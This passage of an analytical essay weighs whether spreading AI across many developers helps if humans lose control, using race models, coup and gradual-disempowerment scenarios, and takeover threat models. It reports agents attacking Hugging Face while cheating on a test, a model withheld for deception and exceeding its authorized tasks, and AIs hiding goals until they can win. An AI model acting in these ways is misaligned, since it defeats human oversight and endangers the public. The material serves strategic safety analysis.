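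This makes waiting valuable. Suppose a release has an 80 percent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of doing harm worth 50. Releasing now has an expected value of 8 − 10, or −2. If six months of testing would show whether the model is safe, the company can release it only if it is, and waiting is worth 8 minus whatever is lost through the delay.

Delay also gives defenders time. Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let trusted defenders use it first. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the few months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available.

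Companies can also hold back what their AIs discover. In early December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* described how the two companies were handling new weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They can still publish the findings later, though other developers' AIs may discover the same weaknesses in the meantime.

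A pessimist might see more danger in keeping weaknesses in codes secret, but that is a reason to tell the people who can repair them, not to tell everyone. Secret knowledge of how to break codes could shorten the leading AI's attack, and rivals can't repair weaknesses they don't know about. Waiting is also worse for someone who expects people to lose control soon, because a release that comes after one AI has taken over is useless.

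### The case for wide access

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an early and forceful argument against licensing the development of powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool won't do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to keep people from using it directly. A few companies would then keep full access to the most powerful technology in the world, while everyone else got a restricted service. People who wanted power would try to steal the models or take over the companies. Enforcing the rules could require surveillance of personal computers, and the imbalance of power might destroy society. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let the many well-meaning people use AI to defend themselves against the few who aren't.

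Some of Howard's arguments have held up poorly. Howard expected that any large company could train a leading model for about $100 million, which would make restrictions futile. The cost has since risen into the billions, making restrictions easier to enforce but Howard's worry about concentrated power more pressing. Howard also argued that developing a model can't do harm, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, when rules that covered only customers' uses would not have applied.

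The writer Ramez Naam compares a world with one extremely powerful AI, built by trustworthy people, with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to capable AIs. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world, as with earlier technologies, but points out that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in too few hands. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to concentrate power over AI should have to provide very strong evidence. In a comment under the essay, a reader replies that diversity isn't good in itself, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

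In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons and doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. But Konwinski worries that a few companies now decide who may work on the best models. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its AI's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models, and reversed it after criticism. Konwinski proposes a "research commons", in which scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. More people could then find mistakes, which is how medicine and aviation became safer. Konwinski concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

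In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI. He thinks that governments have often overreacted to real threats, and that people should accept some risk to keep their freedom.

These writers mostly expect humans to stay in charge. The billions of users Naam describes can check each other only if their AIs work for them, and the laws Howard describes can punish misuse only if courts still have power. People who expect to lose control of AI can't rely on either safeguard after that happens.

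Konwinski's proposal may be the most useful to a pessimist, because independent scientists might try training methods that the companies neglect. Those methods could produce AIs with different goals or lead to a way to align them, and the proposal doesn't require publishing every model. A commons with far fewer chips would probably not produce an AI strong enough to resist the leading one, though its AI might add to a coalition.

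### Why others want to limit the spread

Supporters of limits can accept that concentrated power is dangerous and still object to publishing the most capable models. Developers can offer closed models to millions of people through a service they monitor, so the supporters' strongest argument concerns a narrow set of abilities that could be used to kill many people. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". On this view, software companies and hospitals need the months between a closed model and its open equivalent to prepare. Shortening the lag, as the pessimist wants, would leave them less time.

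In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom found that openness would probably make a singleton less likely, because no group could keep exclusive control of the best methods. He also found that it would make competition tighter when advanced AI arrived. A developer with a long lead can adopt a safety measure that slows it down and still stay ahead, but one with rivals just behind might lose the race by doing so.

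The paper therefore supports one of the pessimist's hopes and confirms one of the main drawbacks. Bostrom also writes that sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals seem good on balance, while sharing source code, scientific results or information about capabilities could make the race more competitive. A pessimist could support sharing safety methods without reservation, but it does little to increase the number of AIs. Openness affects the singleton mainly through the kinds of sharing that Bostrom considers risky.

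### What the law allows

Governments have placed few restrictions on open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover open ones.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, so a strong open model could stay under the threshold.

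China's rules may matter more, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until China adopts a final list, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

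The exemption protects models that people can already download, which no government could recall anyway. New releases are less certain, because even a simple licensing step could let officials delay or block a model they considered too valuable to share. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing before K3.1 Pro and its recent predecessors, the best open model on Raschka's index in early December might have been Amazon's Ergo, with a delay of 177 days instead of 93.

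## Faster races and the chance of keeping control

Each new developer, open or closed, adds a competitor as well as a possible center of power. A company with rivals close behind has a reason to spend less time on safety, which makes it more likely to lose control of its own AI. Pessimists expect people to lose control anyway, but few of them put the chance of keeping it at zero. Lowering that chance would be a drawback of favoring many AIs.

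### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level alone sets the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

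A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and µ and e are both 1. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5 percent of the time and expect 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. From there, a team that cut its safety to 0.4 would expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would expect only 0.243. Both teams therefore stay at 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of disaster and half the expected payoff they would have had if both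 had been careful.

With n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/n. A team in a larger field wins less often, so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster. If µ and e are both 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

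Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when each team knows all the teams' skills. The table shows the results of their formulas for a few cases.

| Maximum skill (µ) | Hostility (e) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any skill level | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
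| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on recklessness. The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's skill, because teams that know they are unskilled take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

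Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and a larger group is more likely to include a skilled team.

### What later models changed

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory, states gain less by cutting safety, so they usually take more precautions.

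Luck also affects whether information makes a race safer. States that can see each other's skill may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states are safer knowing each other's skill than knowing only their own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This favors publishing figures on AI progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, unless a lead of a few weeks would decide the race.

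Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions count, which fits the pessimist's proposal better because several AIs are supposed to survive. If both sides' precautions matter equally, the two teams in the earlier example lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25, because each bears only half the consequences of its own carelessness. The risk then rises from 50 to 75 percent.

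Millidge makes a point in the other direction. If no AI can win outright, a company that arrives a few months late loses some customers but survives, so it has less reason to hurry. This is like lowering e in the original model. With five teams and µ at 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 80 to 20 percent.

That is a large benefit, but it depends on what developers believe during the race. A company that thinks the first powerful AI might dominate will hurry even if that belief is wrong, and nobody yet knows how long a lead an AI needs to dominate.

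Rivals that are slightly behind may be more dangerous than rivals that are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the weaker one is fairly capable, the weaker one gambles on an unsafe version, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, it waits, and catching up raises the risk. The first case supports pessimists who want to close the gap, at least between hostile powers.

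People behaved somewhat like this in a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's unsafe choice could lead the other to make one too.

### From two companies to four

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put rough numbers on a race between AI companies, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that beats human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research and makes a catastrophe more likely for everybody.

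Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. With N companies, the answer is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly rate at which companies discount the future, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because each company has more rivals to take the prize from. The table shows the results, with danger measured as the cumulative hazard of catastrophe.

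| Who sets the pace | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all companies | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two rivals | 5.0 points | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four rivals | 10.6 points | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

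These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose κ so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability. Every company also spends a fixed 5 percent on safety. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

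Going from two companies to three adds 22 percentage points of risk, but going from three to four adds only 6. At least three companies are already close to the front of the race, so a fourth might do less harm than the usual comparison of a few teams with many suggests.

Safety measures can also prompt companies to go faster. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety spending from 5 to 25 percent would lower the risk from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk by tempting states to use more dangerous versions. Sharing safety methods is probably still worthwhile, but it may help less than one would hope.

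Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed, but that adding a cautious public project can make the race safer in some circumstances. Such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work. The paper also found that firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Some people who expect to lose control of AI might join the race for a similar reason.

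The new developer would probably have to be far more careful than the others to improve safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that subsidizing a slightly more careful one can often be harmful. A pessimist who funds another laboratory because it seems a bit more responsible than the leaders could therefore make things worse.

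If every company published every finding at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. Gan finds that companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But today's open models trail the leading models by months, companies keep most of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Releasing one model's weights therefore falls far short of the openness this result requires.

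### Ten developers at 95 percent

Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping control of its AI, these chances are independent, and a single failure is fatal to everyone. The chance that every developer keeps control is then 86 percent with three developers, 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) with ten, and 8 percent with fifty.

The leading developers' chances of success are probably not independent. If they all use the same safety method and it works for all of them or none, ten developers are as safe as one. If that case and full independence are equally likely, the chance that all ten succeed is 77 percent. So similarity between AIs weakens the case for having many of them, but it also makes each additional one less dangerous.

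The result depends even more on whether others can contain a failure. If they contain nine failures in ten, each developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a fatal failure, and ten developers together are safe 95 percent of the time, the same as one developer whose failures nobody can contain. If they contain only half, ten developers are safe 78 percent of the time.

Supporters and opponents of having many developers disagree mainly about whether a rogue AI could be contained. Millidge compares rogue AIs to criminals, who are fairly common but don't bring down a society in which most people cooperate. He thinks the comparison holds if defense is at least about as easy as attack and enough of the other AIs are aligned. If attack is much easier, one AI could do immense damage or take over by itself.

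Pessimists have a particular reason to doubt the comparison, because they expect most AIs to be unaligned. Unaligned AIs might still stop a rival from taking over, but they would do it to protect themselves and could leave people no more in control than before.

People contained the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but this is weak evidence that they could contain the failures that matter most. Those agents mainly wanted to cheat on a test, and a stronger AI that wanted power would probably try harder to avoid discovery.

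If nobody can contain failures, an extra developer may only slightly lower a pessimist's estimate of the chance of keeping control, because that estimate is already low. Suppose five developers each have an even chance of keeping control. The chance that all five succeed is 3.1 percent, and adding a sixth with the same odds lowers it to 1.6 percent. If each had a 95 percent chance, the sixth would lower the figure from 77 to 74 percent. The drop is 1.6 percentage points for the pessimist and almost 4 for the optimist, so two people who agree about everything else could reasonably disagree about whether to add a developer.

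### Learning from failure

Millidge's other argument for many AIs is that people rarely solve a hard problem on the first attempt. If the first powerful AI takes over the world, its makers get only one try. If it is one of many, people can study what went wrong and do better with the next one. He doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have made GPT-4 safe without having seen a system like it. A few years of practice on earlier models produced methods that work reasonably well.

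Suppose ten developers build powerful AIs one after another. The first has a 5 percent chance of losing control, and each later developer learns enough to make its risk a fifth lower than the previous developer's. The chance that all ten keep control is then 80 percent, compared with 60 percent if nobody learns anything. That is still below the 95 percent for a single developer, so learning alone doesn't justify building more AIs if any failure is fatal. The case for building more is much stronger if people can contain the early failures and learn from those too.

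Learning takes time, but the pessimist also wants a short lag between AIs, so that the leading one can't defeat the others before they are ready. If ten companies reach a dangerous level within a few weeks of each other, none has time to learn from the rest.

People could also learn from failures with only one developer. A single company trains many models, and because weak AIs come before strong ones, it can find mistakes in one model and correct them in the next. Other developers add little unless they try different methods or notice problems that the first company missed.

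*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how competition can either delay or hasten the release of AIs. Companies may wait to learn from a competitor's experience, though one of them has to go first and take the risk. When being first has advantages, they may instead release AIs too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. The leading models do seem to be alike, so a hasty race may be the more likely outcome.

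Learning also requires visible failures. An AI that hid its goals until it was strong enough to win would give its makers no failures to study beforehand. The possibility of such an AI is one of the main reasons people become pessimists, so pessimists should expect less from trial and error than Millidge does.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI ever rebelled. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can press for better treatment by withdrawing their work, money or support. If AIs do most of the work, this pressure weakens, and voting may not be enough to replace it.

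The losses could reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who no longer pay much tax. The companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and on AIs that write the news, which may persuade voters that the arrangement is fine. Eventually people could have no practical way to change course, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

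Competition speeds this up. Suppose a company earns a 5 percent profit, and having people check its AIs' decisions adds 10 percent to its costs. If a rival drops the checks and lowers its prices, the company has to drop its checks too or lose money on every sale. An army that waits for a human commander's approval may face a similar choice against one that doesn't. A monopoly would also be tempted to save money on human checks, but it could afford to keep them.

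Several AIs holding each other in check would not prevent this kind of loss, because each could respect the others' power while people's share of power shrank. Laws could require companies to keep people in charge of important decisions, but a country that passed them might fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom's tax on ruthless minds has the same weakness.

The proposal is also less useful to pessimists who expect people to lose control gradually. If people hand power bit by bit to AIs in many companies, agencies and armies, many AIs will probably end up sharing it anyway. These pessimists would gain little from adding developers, and the faster race would leave people less time to object.

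### How more developers make a halt harder

A halt works only if every developer capable of breaking it complies. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 73 percent with three developers, 35 percent with ten and 4 percent with thirty. With more developers, inspectors would also have more data centers to check. If developers have already published strong models, people could keep improving private copies after the companies stopped.

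Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede this, even though they favor a world with several AIs. They prefer limits on computing power and other resources, partly because slower progress would give people more time to coordinate. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

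Companies might slow down without a treaty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when two firms would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, both hold back, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At levels of danger in between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

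A pessimist who thinks the danger is very large should therefore take voluntary restraint more seriously, provided the firms agree about the danger. But Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their model has only two firms. With ten firms, each would have more rivals to watch, and one defector could undo the restraint of the other nine.

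An agreement may also fail to limit speed. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast they can go. Audits could still make the companies more careful, but in Gan's model each would have as much reason to hurry as before.

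Some people who want a halt have a fallback plan in case no agreement comes in time. They expect the race would then end with one country or coalition far enough ahead to disarm the others. With no rival left to beat, that power could stop before building superintelligence. It would need AIs that can find secret weapons and AI projects anywhere in the world. Supporters think these AIs would be easier to align than superintelligences, because their job is narrow and they wouldn't have to design ever-smarter successors. To avoid permanent stagnation, the winner could set a date to reconsider the halt, perhaps a century later.

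The plan has serious problems. The AIs would need enough military power that no country could switch them off, which is close to the loss of control the pause is meant to prevent. The winners might also be the people least willing to stop, since AI would just have given them control of the world. American dominance around 2000 would have been a poor basis for a pause lasting centuries, because China has since become a strong rival.

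Still, this kind of halt doesn't require an international agreement, so someone can accept premise 2 and keep some hope for it. But it requires a clear leader, which the proposal is meant to prevent. If a pessimist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leader's AIs would obey the leader, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would then stop, adding developers would put at risk a 5 percent chance of a halt. That is small, but larger than the chance of keeping control that the sixth developer took away in the earlier example.

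### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in August and September 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

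*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new rules that followed at OpenAI. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to public use. The company says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Google released models faster that autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

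OpenAI's decisions count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which companies with close rivals always give up safety for speed. OpenAI withheld a nearly ready model even though it had rivals level with it or slightly ahead. Its caution doesn't seem to have set it back much, since it was back in second place within two months.

But the pauses were short, and the September one came after something had already gone wrong. In Gan's example, slowing all three companies enough to delay the end of the race by a month would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 73 percent. Pausing one company for eleven days would lower it much less. OpenAI may have lost little because it didn't slow down for long.

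OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks, both of which customers would dislike. A company is more likely to neglect a danger that customers can't see, such as an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that delaying a release for more testing may lose a company customers to less careful competitors, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over time.

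Google's four releases in seven weeks are harder to interpret. Google may have hurried its testing, or the releases may be versions of one system that it tested together. Release dates don't show how much care went into a model, and nobody outside the company can say how many models it held back.

The events also can't show what OpenAI would have done with fewer rivals. It might have paused for months, or it might have felt less need to impress customers and regulators with its caution. The race models suggest that a pause is more likely, as does AI companies' common complaint that slowing down alone would only let a competitor take the lead.

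## When the trade is worth making

Favoring many AIs means accepting a lower chance of keeping control in exchange for a better result if people lose it. A short formula can compare this loss with the gain.

### The break-even point

Let c be the chance that people keep control of AI, and give that future a value of 1. If people lose control, let π be the chance that several AIs end up in power, m the value of that outcome, and u the value of a future run by a single AI. The expected value of the future is:

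c + (1 − c)[πm + (1 − π)u]

Suppose m is 0.05 and u is 0.01, so a future shared by several AIs is a twentieth as good as one people control. Suppose also that spreading AI raises π from 0.4 to 0.7 but cuts c by 30 percent. These numbers are invented, though simple assumptions could produce m and u. For example, each of five AIs might have an independent 1 percent chance of having good values, which gives about a 5 percent chance that at least one does, and the others might not want the distant galaxies.

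An average takeover is then worth 0.026 without diffusion and 0.038 with it. Someone who puts c at 10 percent should value the future at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.026, or 0.123, without diffusion. Diffusion would lower c to 7 percent and the total to 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.038, or 0.105. For someone who puts c at 1 percent, diffusion would raise the total from 0.036 to 0.045.

To find the point where the two options are equal, let A and B be the value of an average takeover without and with diffusion, and let d be the fraction by which diffusion cuts c. Diffusion pays if c is below:

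(B − A) / [(B − A) + d(1 − B)]

In the example, this is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.3 × 0.962), or about 4 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Diffusion pays if c is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Diffusion cuts c by 10% instead of 30% | 11% |
| Diffusion cuts c by 50% | 2.4% |
| Diffusion raises π only to 0.5 | 1.4% |
| m is 0.20 | 18% |
| m is 0.02 | 1.0% |
| u is 0.03 | 2.0% |
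| Half of all multipolar takeovers soon end in a singleton | 2.0% |
| m is 0.01, the same as u | never |

If several unaligned AIs would be no better than one, diffusion has no benefit to outweigh its downside, however small c is. This would be true for someone with linear values who thinks every unaligned AI is a rival for resources. If competition or war made m lower than u, diffusion would do harm even if people were certain to lose control.

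A 30-point rise in π is probably generous, because rough estimates of how long a lead an AI needs imply that halving the lag lowers the leader's chance of dominating by only 5 to 10 points. With a 10-point rise, the break-even is 1.4 percent. A 30 percent cut in c looks less extreme. In Gan's race model, adding a fourth company lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 19 percent, a cut of about a quarter.

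Few pessimists are sure of their estimate of c, but because the formula is linear in c, only the average matters. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance that c is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent has an average of 5.9 percent and should reject the trade in the original example. The possible losses are also much larger than the possible gains. Diffusion adds at most 0.012, when c is zero, but subtracts about 0.14 if c is 50 percent.

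### Misuse and lost time

The formula starts with who controls AI, so it leaves out harm that people do with AI before anyone loses control. Bioweapons and cyberattacks are the main worries about open models. If diffusion adds a chance x that misuse destroys civilization, the total after diffusion shrinks by the fraction x. For someone who puts c at 1 percent, x would have to be 20 percent to cancel the gain, because they already expect little from the future. If c is 3 percent, the gain is smaller and an x of 5 percent cancels it.

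Most misuse would do less than that. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be one of the worst events in history, yet it would barely change a total that measures how whole galaxies are used. A pessimist who finds that result unacceptable shouldn't rely on the formula alone.

A faster race also makes the loss of control happen sooner. The lower value of c already accounts for the lost time for safety research, but not for the years of ordinary life that people would lose. Those years matter much more to someone who thinks mainly about people alive now than to someone who thinks mainly about the distant future.

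### Takeover by a small group of people

People could keep control of AI and still lose their freedom if a few of them used it to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI makes this easier. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a ruler could replace them with AIs that obey only one person. A company's chief executive could secretly train AIs to be loyal to the executive, and those AIs could pass the loyalty on to the systems they build, including military ones. A small group might also be the only people with access to the strongest AIs for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

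Coups have often succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as nobody else intervened. A group that controlled a fraction of an army's robots might therefore be able to take over a country, and a country far enough ahead in AI might then dominate the rest of the world.

To include this danger, let h be the chance that a small group seizes power if people keep control of AI, and g the value of the future that follows. The first term of the formula changes from c to c[1 − h(1 − g)]. Suppose g is 0.2 and diffusion lowers h from 0.3 to 0.1. The break-even value of c in the original example then rises from 4 to about 10 percent. If diffusion lowers h from 0.5 to 0.1, it is worthwhile at any value of c. Someone who thinks a coup is the most likely disaster may therefore have good reason to spread AI without being pessimistic about control. For someone who puts c at 1 percent, coups hardly affect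 the result, because AI would obey people in so few futures.

The value of g is controversial. Tom Davidson, who worked on the coup report, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human ruler could be worse than an AI one. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behavior. The people most likely to seize control of the world also tend to be manipulative, self-obsessed and callous, and some enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI that seized power would have failed to accept human correction, but its developers might still have given it fairly good goals.

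Davidson sees problems with his own argument. We know roughly how much people's values vary but much less about how much AIs' values will vary, so an AI that takes over could be far stranger than any human. Tyrants who behave badly only to gain power might behave better once their power is secure. Davidson also expects AIs to spend more of their training on automated tasks that reward success and ignore kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover*, considers this the main objection and expects such training to make AIs both more likely to take over and worse if they do.

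Developments since then favor the objection. Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how to cheat on a test. This weakens any inference from how pleasant chatbots are to how well AIs would use a galaxy, though it doesn't show that they would use it badly.

If Davidson is right, losing control to AIs is less of a disaster than pessimists assume, so a cut in c does less harm. With u at 0.3 and m at 0.5, the break-even in the original example rises to 26 percent. His argument also adds a reason to prevent coups, which makes the trade still more attractive.

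### How far wider access prevents a coup

Forethought considers a single AI project especially dangerous. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Several projects of similar strength could test each other's AIs and supply different parts of the military, so that secret loyalties in one company's AIs would not be enough for a coup.

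But a serious risk remains even with several equal companies. If the army orders robots from five suppliers and the robots all have to obey the president, the president can still use them in a coup. Open models wouldn't help much against a company whose unreleased AI was far stronger, especially if AI was improving so fast that a few months made an enormous difference.

Forethought recommends sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. Most people should be able to use AIs for strategy and general planning. Those who protect critical systems should get AI hacking abilities first. A company's employees and auditors need access to the AIs that do AI research, so that they can catch anyone tampering with the next model. Weapons design should stay restricted, but several branches of government should oversee it.

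The advice implies that much of the protection comes from moving from one holder to several trusted ones, which doesn't require open weights. If sharing with auditors and legislators cut h from 0.3 to 0.15 and left c at 10 percent, the gain would be 0.012. The broad diffusion in the example lowers h further but also cuts c, and it would gain almost nothing if c started at 10 percent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that safety depends on whether people can hold the powerful accountable and challenge their decisions. Those safeguards work only while people are in charge.

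### Linear values over the long future

For someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well, the case for many AIs depends on whether a rare few would be good and whether the others would leave them room. On this view, a human-controlled future might be far from ideal, since few people would devote distant galaxies to creating good lives. If people would achieve only a fifth of what is possible, and the example's 0.05 and 0.01 are measured against the best possible future, then m is 0.25 and u is 0.05 relative to human control, and the break-even rises from 4 to 20 percent.

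The same doubts about people make coups seem worse. Forethought concludes from its model of moral diversity that preventing small-group coups matters more than preventing broader forms of concentration, such as growing wealth inequality. Someone with linear values might therefore care more about preventing a few people from seizing power than about how many AIs would hold it after an AI takeover.

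The trade is most likely to be worth making on this view, but if the AIs' values are nearly identical, m falls back toward u and the break-even falls toward zero.

### Concern for people alive now

According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and would have about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. An AI that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them by accident as it expanded its industry, for example by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern might be enough for an AI to spare them.

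Redwood gives about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have this slight concern and about a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't be enough. It might not be enough if several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down, because any AI that protected people would lose ground to the others. Having more rogue AIs also makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from causing mass death, for instance through a pandemic.

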